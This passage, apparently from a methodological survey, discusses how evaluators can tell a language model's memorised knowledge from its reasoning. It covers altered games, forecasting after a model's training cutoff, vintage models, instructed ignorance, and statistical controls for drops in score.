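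Mistral Large cooperated fully when the Stag Hunt had its usual names, but not when the same payoffs came with the names from the Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that the names affected its play, although its scores varied widely between games. The design also has a weakness, because changing both the names and the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma produces the ordinary Stag Hunt, which a model may remember too.

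An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating gives better evidence. Always defecting earns 64 points against it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest possible score, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 62.6 with the plain prompt. Assuming the opponent used the same pattern in the Stag Hunt, always defecting would earn 48 there, always cooperating 56, and matching its moves 64. DeepSeek R1 averaged 47.8, about what always defecting would earn. None of the eight models averaged more than 52 with this prompt. The earlier rounds showed the pattern, but few of the models made much use of it.

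This doesn't prove that DeepSeek R1 remembered the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is also the cautious choice in the Stag Hunt. A single-round game with one best move would be easier to interpret. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) includes one called the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating earns 10 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other player defects. An evaluator should pair it with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so that a model that always cooperates gets only one right. Comprehension questions about the payoffs, like those in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), can then show whether the model understood each game.

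### Rock-Paper-Scissors in reverse

Georgousis and colleagues also reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. This is the ordinary game with the names "rock" and "paper" swapped, so it's no harder for someone who has never played either version. The models played 24 rounds against an opponent that repeated a fixed pattern. A win earned one point, a loss lost one, and random play would average zero.

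| Model | Plain prompt, usual rules | Plain prompt, reversed | Step-by-step prompt, usual rules | Step-by-step prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
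| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 12.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 19.0 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

With the plain prompt, seven of the eight models scored below zero under the reversed rules, which is worse than choosing at random. Recall of the usual rules would explain this, because a model that correctly predicts its opponent will play rock and responds with paper wins the ordinary game but loses the reversed one. The averages come from only five games each and varied a lot, but the pattern across models is hard to attribute to chance.

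The step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from −12.4 to 18.4, and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4 also recovered well. These models could evidently use the reversed rules when the prompt led them to work out their moves. The other models' negative scores are harder to explain without asking them which move beats which.

Changing the payoffs in this game is trickier than it looks. In another version, paper earned three points for beating rock, and rock lost three. Let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Rock then earns $s-3p$ on average, paper $3r-s$ and scissors $p-r$. An opponent gives away no advantage only if all three are equal, which requires

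$$r=p=\tfrac15,\qquad s=\tfrac35.$$

The best protection is to play scissors most often, even though its own payoffs haven't changed. Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift toward the moves with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation, but a model that plays more paper because it can win three points may have moved away from the balanced strategy. Against an opponent that still chooses at random, though, paper is the best move, earning an average of 2/3 of a point per round. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the right response to each opponent before judging a model's play.

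*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a simpler test, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper earned two dollars for beating rock. The equilibrium strategy was to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, but the model gave much the same response as for the ordinary game.

Neutral names would help show whether the familiar words cause such errors. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recoded the moves in Rock-Paper-Scissors because models can favor the usual names or particular numbers. If a model plays the reversed game well with neutral names but badly with "rock", "paper" and "scissors", it can follow the rules, but the familiar names interfere.

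## Using material the model cannot have learned from

Disguised and rewritten scenarios still start from something the model may know. An evaluator can instead try to rule out prior knowledge by using new or unpublished stories, using events after the model's training cutoff, training a model only on old text, or telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows. The last method is by far the easiest but the least effective.

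### New stories and forgotten books

In ANIMASK, Zhang and colleagues had language models take over the characters partway through 40 stories. Twenty were science fiction, fantasy, horror and realist stories from 2026 issues of English-language magazines. The other 20 were unpublished scripts for short Chinese dramas, including romances, family dramas and war stories.

A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a story. Google published its description of Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the six models in the study, in August 2026, so a story from that January might have been in its training data. The researchers therefore also ran memory tests on every story.

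New stories can still have predictable endings. Thirty-nine of the 40 originals resolve their central conflict, so a model that always predicted a resolution would be right 97.5% of the time. Most of the scripts also end happily. A model can learn these conventions from thousands of older stories, so a correct prediction needn't show much reasoning about the new one.

An evaluator can measure how many questions about a story a model can answer without reading it by giving the model only the genre and a one-line premise. If the model gets 70% right that way and 75% after reading the story, reading added only five points. Questions about details that the genre doesn't determine, such as who finds the letter, are harder to guess.

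The author's ending is known, but it isn't the only reasonable one. When models played the characters in ANIMASK, only seven of 240 runs ended with a goal achieved. That result is evidence of how cautiously the models play characters, but a character who declines a deal hasn't made an error in reasoning. Copyright also prevents Zhang and colleagues from redistributing the stories, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same texts.

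Old books that hardly anyone reads are easier to share. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can answer like an English-language writer from 1831–1930, using 187 texts and avoiding well-known authors. It also included a name cloze, in which the model must fill in a name removed from a passage. The test used 60 passages from 16 of the books, with names that were hard to guess. Four models, including GPT-5.4, got none right in 240 attempts.

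The researchers then turned the cloze into a multiple-choice test. Models that did better at picking the names from a book did no better on the benchmark questions about it (a correlation of −0.014). This is good evidence that memory of the books wasn't raising the scores. The result may not hold for later models, which may learn the books better because they are public.

### Events after the training cutoff

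A model can't recall the result of an election held after its training ended, but it can look the result up if it has web search. The evaluator has to turn search off or limit it to documents from before the election, and should check those documents for later edits.

Evaluators usually test forecasting by asking a model for the probability of a future event, then waiting to see whether it happens. To avoid the wait, they can run a *backtest*, which asks about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. But the model may have learned the outcomes in training. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) worked out how to measure how much this distorts the results.

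They score a forecast by its squared error, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *inflation* of a backtest is the amount by which leaked knowledge reduces the average error:

$$\text{inflation}=\text{average honest error}-\text{average measured error}.$$

The honest error is the error the same model would have made using only the information it was allowed to have. A vague memory of the outcome can inflate the score nearly as much as a clear one. Suppose an event happened and an honest forecast would have been 60%, for a squared error of 0.16. If some memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04. The inflation is 0.12, three quarters of the 0.16 that perfect memory would give.

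Nobody can observe the error a model would make if it had not learned the outcomes. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff and treats better scores before the cutoff as a sign of leakage. But a model also has more current background knowledge for events near its cutoff than for later ones. If its training ended in December 2025, it may know the candidates and recent polls for an election in January 2026, but it may not know who is running in an election a year later. Its forecasts would therefore get worse for later events even if it had never learned any outcomes.

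Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that were all resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in squared error relative to human forecasters. The usual check would have wrongly flagged those four models as having seen answers in training.

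The check can also miss leakage, so equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of it. Zhang and Stadie proved that the scores alone put almost no limit on how much leakage has inflated measured performance. If the measured error is 0.15, the error without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow that range.

An evaluator therefore needs some outside information. They can look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually while knowledge of outcomes stops there. Or they can compare the model with one that hasn't learned the outcomes but whose general knowledge fades at a similar rate.

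To test these methods, the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens, including invented news about 988 forecasting questions. The training data was the same except that only one copy's news gave the outcomes. That copy's error was 0.063 lower than the other's on questions with 64 documents giving the outcome, and there was no difference on questions with none. At the artificial cutoff, errors jumped by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other.

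The results for commercial models were less clear. When Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with models from other families, they found no significant jump at the models' own cutoffs. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 of the questions came from before that date, and the comparison with other families gave a jump of 0.034, which could be chance. Some leakage into GPT-5.5's forecasts seems likely, but its size is uncertain. The other models could also have some leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.05 to 0.11.

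A jump at the training cutoff measures leakage about events near the cutoff. Waterloo happened two centuries earlier, so these methods don't make it a valid test of reasoning.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have also trained "vintage" models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. The best known is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed this talkie model as one of the largest of its kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

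*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares TypewriterLM, a model trained for the paper, with other vintage models. The table gives each model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%. It also shows how many historical events from before its cutoff each model could both date and explain. If a model had a version with extra training to follow instructions or hold conversations, the event score is for that version.

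| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 22.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.55 billion parameters, scored 28.2% on the science questions, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 51.6%.

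Keeping later facts out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that the library catalog had dated by their first issue.

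They also asked the models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. No model could date and explain more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence that TypewriterLM had not learned about later events, since it managed only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. The evidence is stronger for talkie, which recalled about a third of the earlier events and none of the later ones, although it gave some correct information about 0.9% of the later ones.

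Modern ideas can also enter a vintage model when developers train it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built the training answers almost entirely from words in old source passages.

These models are not yet strong enough to stand in for a modern one. Levine and colleagues gave talkie worked examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, and it produced only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, even when they excluded questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered, though the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic.

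Modern wording also puts vintage models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took everyday situations from a common-sense test and had Claude rewrite them in older English. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's went from 51.2% to 52.3%. So part of talkie's apparent weakness comes from the language of the tests. But even with the older wording, talkie was only about level with Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of its size. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found that talkie led a group of open models when they measured the probability each model assigned to authentic period answers. When the models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones couldn't compete with commercial models.

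Talkie is also hard to use for testing reasoning about historical battles. Its training text covers Waterloo, so it can't be used to test reasoning about that battle without recall. The text should contain little about Salerno in 1943, but it also contains little about the tanks, aircraft and radios of that war. If Talkie made a bad choice in a test on Salerno, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the cause was poor reasoning or missing background.

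Models with more recent cutoffs have less of this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) has 12 models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but each has only 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 XL. A round of pretraining took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. These models approach Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B in common sense and language comprehension, but they are still far weaker than leading models. Testing even a strong vintage model would show only what that model can do, not how much GPT-5.5 relies on recall.

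### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

An evaluator can easily write "use only knowledge from before 1815" at the top of a prompt. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 475 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of about 200 questions came before every model's cutoff, and the rest came after every cutoff. The instruction told the models to use only what they could have known before 1 January 2023.

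If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done equally well on the older and newer questions. Without it, they did much better on the older ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make the method less reliable for famous battles.

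Some of the remaining 52% probably isn't leakage, because this comparison before and after a cutoff has the weakness that Zhang and Stadie identified. Li and colleagues note that human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243. But people keep up with the news, while a model's general knowledge stops at its cutoff, so the human scores can't rule out the effect of fresher knowledge. Li and colleagues may also have used the wrong model scores in their comparison with humans. They give the models' gap as about 0.13 there, but the gaps they report elsewhere with the instruction are 0.064 and 0.086.

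The timing is better evidence. GPT-5.1's errors rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its own cutoff a few months later. General knowledge should fade more gradually, although quarterly averages can't show exactly when the errors rose.

Forbidden information sometimes appeared in a model's explanation. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application, which they did in March 2023, after the date in the instruction. But when the models reasoned in writing, more than 98% of their explanations contained no forbidden information, and the gap remained. It was larger for the models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067). An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model has ignored an outcome just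 because its explanation doesn't mention it.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that instructing a model to pretend it has an earlier knowledge cutoff works much better for direct questions than for indirect ones. With DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the instruction succeeded about 82.5% of the time for facts such as who was president on a given date, and 70.0% for the older meanings of words. It succeeded only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics would be in 2020, but many models gave an answer that depended on the pandemic, such as 2021.

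On these indirect questions, DeepSeek R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and o3 about 50%. The difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that reasoning models are worse at ignoring what they know. In the Olympics question, a model can use the four-year cycle to work out the answer an uninformed person would give. A forecast has no such definite answer, so the model has to guess how uncertain it would have been, and knowing the outcome can easily bias that guess.

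Better instructions help models keep to a pretended cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4% under strict scoring, while "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 25.1%. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The same instructions raised its average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%.

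The right answer to all of those questions was no, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. Also, a model that denies Waterloo when told it is 1810 still contains information about the battle and may use it when asked how Napoleon should deploy his army.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Realism | Known outcome | Cost | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
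| New or unpublished fiction | Detailed, but invented and often conventional | Yes, though other endings are possible | Finding, licensing and screening stories | Once the text or a summary enters training data |
| Events after the cutoff | High | Only after a wait | Many questions and a lot of patience | When a model with a later cutoff appears |
| Models trained on old text | Real events, but a weak model | Yes | Collecting clean text and training a model | The events stay usable, but the model falls behind |
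| Instructed ignorance | Real events, pretended ignorance | Yes | Almost nothing | It is unreliable from the start |

Events after the cutoff are the best choice for testing judgment about the real world, if the evaluator can wait. New fiction suits questions about characters and plots, and the answers are available immediately. Vintage models are more useful for research on what a model can learn from old text than for judging a modern product. No test should rely on instructed ignorance alone to prevent recall.

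Comparing several models makes staleness worse, because the events have to come after every model's cutoff. Evaluators can preserve some of the test's value by recording each model's forecasts before the outcomes are known. Later models may learn the outcomes, but the recorded forecasts were made without them, so Zhang and Stadie could use old forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 to check GPT-5.5.

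## What a fall in score shows and what it does not

Suppose a model picks the right winner for 90% of famous battles when they have their real names, and for 70% when the evaluator has disguised them. This 20-point fall has at least four possible causes, and several can contribute at once, so it does not by itself show that memory was worth 20 points.

The score may have fallen because the disguise kept the model from using something it remembered, which is the effect the evaluator wants to detect. The disguise may also have made the battles less clear or harder to judge, so that a good historian would do worse too. A changed fact that looks like a misprint has the same effect. The new wording may cause the model trouble unrelated to memory, as when a tokenizer splits strange words into awkward pieces. Some of the fall may be chance, because a model that answers the same questions twice rarely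 gets exactly the same score.

Two scores can't separate these causes. The evaluator has to add a comparison in which they predict different results.

### Adding obscure battles

As with renamed stories and reworded puzzles, the natural control is material that the model hardly remembers. Here that means obscure battles, named and disguised in the same way as the famous ones. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

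| Battles | Named | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Obscure | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

If the disguise alone lowers the score by about 6 points, the other 14 points of the fall are due to fame. Doumanas and colleagues couldn't calculate this for CMDEF because they had no scores for named battles.

The next step is to ask how far chance could move the 14 points. With 100 separate scenarios in each of the four conditions, the standard error is

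$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10+0.70\times0.30+0.72\times0.28+0.66\times0.34}{100}}\approx0.085,$$

or 8.5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 31 points. If fame made no difference at all, a gap of 14 points or more in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in ten. So the result is inconclusive, even though 14 points looks like a lot.

The evaluator can do better by using the same 100 battles in both the named and the disguised condition and comparing the answers battle by battle. Some battles are easy in either version and some are hard in either version, and pairing removes that variation. If a share $b$ of the battles go from right to wrong and a share $c$ go from wrong to right, the standard error of the fall is

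$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose answers change from right to wrong on 22 of the famous battles and 8 of the obscure ones, and from wrong to right on 2 of each. The percentages in the table stay the same, but the standard error of the 14-point difference is now 5.4, and the interval runs from about 3 to 25. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 245 battles in each condition to get the same precision.

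Pairing reduces the standard error only if the two answers about a battle tend to be both right or both wrong. If they were unrelated, about 27 famous battles would go from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, and the standard error would be no smaller than without pairing. Asking about each battle several times makes the results steadier, but it is no substitute for more battles, because twenty answers about Waterloo give no evidence about other battles.

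Even a precise figure of 14 points could be wrong. It is too low if the model recognizes some of the disguised famous battles, because the 70% then still includes recall. It may be too high if accounts of famous battles contain more identifying detail, because the evaluator has to cut more from them and may remove more useful information. The obscure battles should therefore match the famous ones as closely as possible in length, period and difficulty.

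### What people's scores add

People can serve as a control group too. If an altered problem is no harder for people than the original, a model's lower score on it probably doesn't come from a flaw in the problem. This was a central issue in a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy.

Psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver is told that the letter string *a b c d* becomes *a b c e* and is asked what *i j k l* becomes. Most people answer *i j k m*. The alphabet is so common in training text that a model might solve such problems by imitation, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled it. One of their alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *o p d i c s e*. In it, *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, so *p d i c* should become *p d i s*. Hodel and West also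 gave the problems to people, to confirm that the problems were valid rather than to rank GPT-3 against human solvers.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger test with 263 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same when the letters of the alphabet were reordered or replaced with symbols, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 45%. On the hardest problems, people and models did badly with any alphabet, so their scores had little room to fall.

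Lewis and Mitchell also altered digit matrices, in which the solver fills in the missing cell of a grid. In an easy one, the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank. The blank had always been in the bottom right corner. They put it in a random position, or kept it there and replaced the digits with symbols:

| | Original | Blank in a random position | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
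| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank probably doesn't make the problems harder, given the human scores in the first row. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it wasn't confused about which cell was missing.

Yet this large fall is poor evidence that the model had recalled answers, because Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrices for their study. The score more likely fell because a model can answer by continuing the text when the blank comes last, but not when it comes earlier. This is a real weakness that didn't show in the original scores. A human baseline can show that a variant is fair to people, but it can't show which of a model's weaknesses the variant has exposed.

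Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, similarly argued that GPT-4 scored low on the shuffled-alphabet problems because they require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to look up the letters' positions. When they told this version not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the code made the difference. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score a little, but not to the human level.

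Lewis and Mitchell had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They wrote that solving these problems requires knowing only which letter follows which, not that *b* is the sixth letter. In their own check, GPT-4 could always name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, and it named the previous one 97% of the time when either letter had moved. Trouble with counting is therefore a weak explanation for failures on problems that need only the next letter. It is a better explanation for failures on problems that skip a letter, since Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

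According to Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the test with code also covered only 120 problems, and when GPT-4 refused to answer, the researchers asked again until it did. Lewis and Mitchell point out that code helped less with two of the six kinds of problem, sorting a string and repairing one, where turning letters into numbers is less useful. Still, a model that could only imitate strings from the ordinary alphabet shouldn't reach human accuracy just because it can look up positions. The shuffled alphabets exposed a weakness in GPT-4, but the original scores probably didn't depend only on imitation.

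In Lewis and Mitchell's third test, the difference between GPT-4's fall in score and people's could easily be due to chance. They used 18 problems in which the solver decides which of two stories is more like a third, and rewrote the correct story to remove similarities of phrasing. GPT-4 fell from 31 right out of 36 to 26, or about 14 points. People fell by about 8 points, from 78% to 70%, so the rewriting probably made the problems somewhat harder for everyone. GPT-4 therefore fell 5 or 6 points more than people did, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, even if we treat all 36 answers as independent, which they aren't. Lewis and Mitchell rightly conclude that 18 stories are too few to settle the size of the effect.

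### Puzzles with no solution

Sometimes the variant itself is faulty. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported Apple study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and they concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

In one of the puzzles, several actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for more, but with three seats the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted every one as a failure, as Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus.

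A grading program that accepts only a valid list of crossings would give zero to a model that correctly answered "this is impossible". Lawsen writes that models lost points for recognizing this, but gives no examples. The zeros are meaningless either way, because no answer could have scored anything else. Twelve people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 8,192 ways, so a short program that tried every legal crossing would have shown almost at once that the puzzle has no solution.

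Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They maintain that their main finding still holds, because most of the models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking usually went wrong after about four crossings, though it could make 31 correct moves in another puzzle. They suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. That explanation doesn't fit the three-pair case very well, since it is the medieval puzzle of the three jealous husbands with new characters.

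Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. This case has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Every actor is always with the right agent, so there is no need to check whether a crossing breaks the rules. The model did much worse with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against it could mislead even without the impossible cases.

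The new test also used a different model from the original study. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs in a two-seat boat, where most of the earlier models had failed. Removing the impossible cases can't explain that improvement, because the three-pair puzzle was always solvable. The early failures were therefore limits of particular models rather than of all models that reason at length.

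The same dispute covered the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, it solves 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones, with no change in how well it reasons.

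Lawsen argued that the models understood the method and stopped early because the lists of moves were so long. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The standard program is also in many textbooks, so a model could have written it from memory, which is why Shojaee and colleagues object to such tests. In a better test, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain the whole collapse, though even this version needs every batch of moves to be right.

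### Memorizing and learning at once

Sometimes a model whose score falls had been using both recall and reasoning. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ava says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be a knight, because then Ava would be one too and her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ava is a knight. If Ben says instead that at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses. If he were lying, they would both be knights, but knights don't lie. So Ben is a knight and Ava is a knave.

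Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used a program to generate thousands of these puzzles and make small changes like this one. They then defined a memorization score:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{consistency}).$$

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If the model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those after the change, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 0.6. The score is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, because the model fails 36 of the 100 puzzles only after they are changed.

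Those 36 needn't all be memorized. A model that remembers nothing and solves any version with probability 0.5, independently each time, would have an accuracy of 0.5, a consistency of 0.5 and a score of 0.25. The score therefore has to be compared with the score on puzzles the model has never seen. Xie and colleagues could make this comparison because they trained the models themselves. They gave Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters and held out others for testing. The scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 for puzzles with eight characters. Since all the puzzles came from the same generator, memorization is the natural explanation for the difference.

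But the models also got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles with one number of characters generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones. There are far too many possible puzzles for the improvement to come from remembering answers.

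In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B entirely on wrong answers, and it still improved. Each wrong answer changed the roles of some characters at random, so many of the other roles were still right, and the model may have learned from those. GPT-4o mini improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

The memorization score can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If its accuracy on the training puzzles goes from 0.50 to 0.95 and its consistency from 0.4 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.38 because the model now solves many more puzzles. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 3 8B as training went on. An evaluator who reported only the score would miss the gain in consistency, so accuracy and consistency should be reported beside it.

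The memorization score also depends on the kind of change. Rewording the puzzles lowered accuracy less than changing what the characters claimed did. When the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, the models got almost nothing right, and Llama 3 8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. The model had most likely learned that knights tell the truth and ignored the new definition, a habit that would affect every puzzle whether or not it had memorized that puzzle. The score can't mean that it had memorized 80% of the puzzles in one test and far fewer in another.

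### Turning a new problem into an old one

A model can solve a new puzzle by matching it to a familiar template and applying the usual solution. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) calls this *pattern-based reasoning* and treats memorization as the extreme case, in which the model has seen exactly the same problem before.

They tested the idea with puzzles about what people know. In the classic one, children can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. In a new version, a coach gives each of ten gymnasts a sheet that shows which of the others reached the final, and announces that at least one did. Your sheet shows one finalist. In the first round of questions, she says she knows her own result. You can conclude that you didn't reach the final, because if you had, she would have seen your name among the finalists and couldn't have been sure about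 herself.

When everyone can see everyone else, the solver can use a shortcut. If $k$ people reached the final and the coach announced at least $q$, the finalists first know their result in round $k-q+1$, and the others know one round later. Gabay and colleagues also wrote puzzles in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. The shortcut fails in these puzzles, so the solver has to list the possible combinations and cross some out after each round. The researchers told the solver that at least eight of the ten people had the status in question, which leaves 56 combinations to start with.

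They gave both kinds of puzzle three classic settings and four new ones. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers:

| Model | Everyone visible, classic | Everyone visible, new | Partial view, classic | Partial view, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
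| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When everyone was visible, a new setting made almost no difference. With partial views, several scores were no better than the roughly 0.50 expected from guessing "yes" or "no" at random. Some were much worse, probably because the models often answered "I don't know", which was never correct. An evaluator who had only disguised the classic puzzles would have missed these failures and might have concluded that the models reason from the text.

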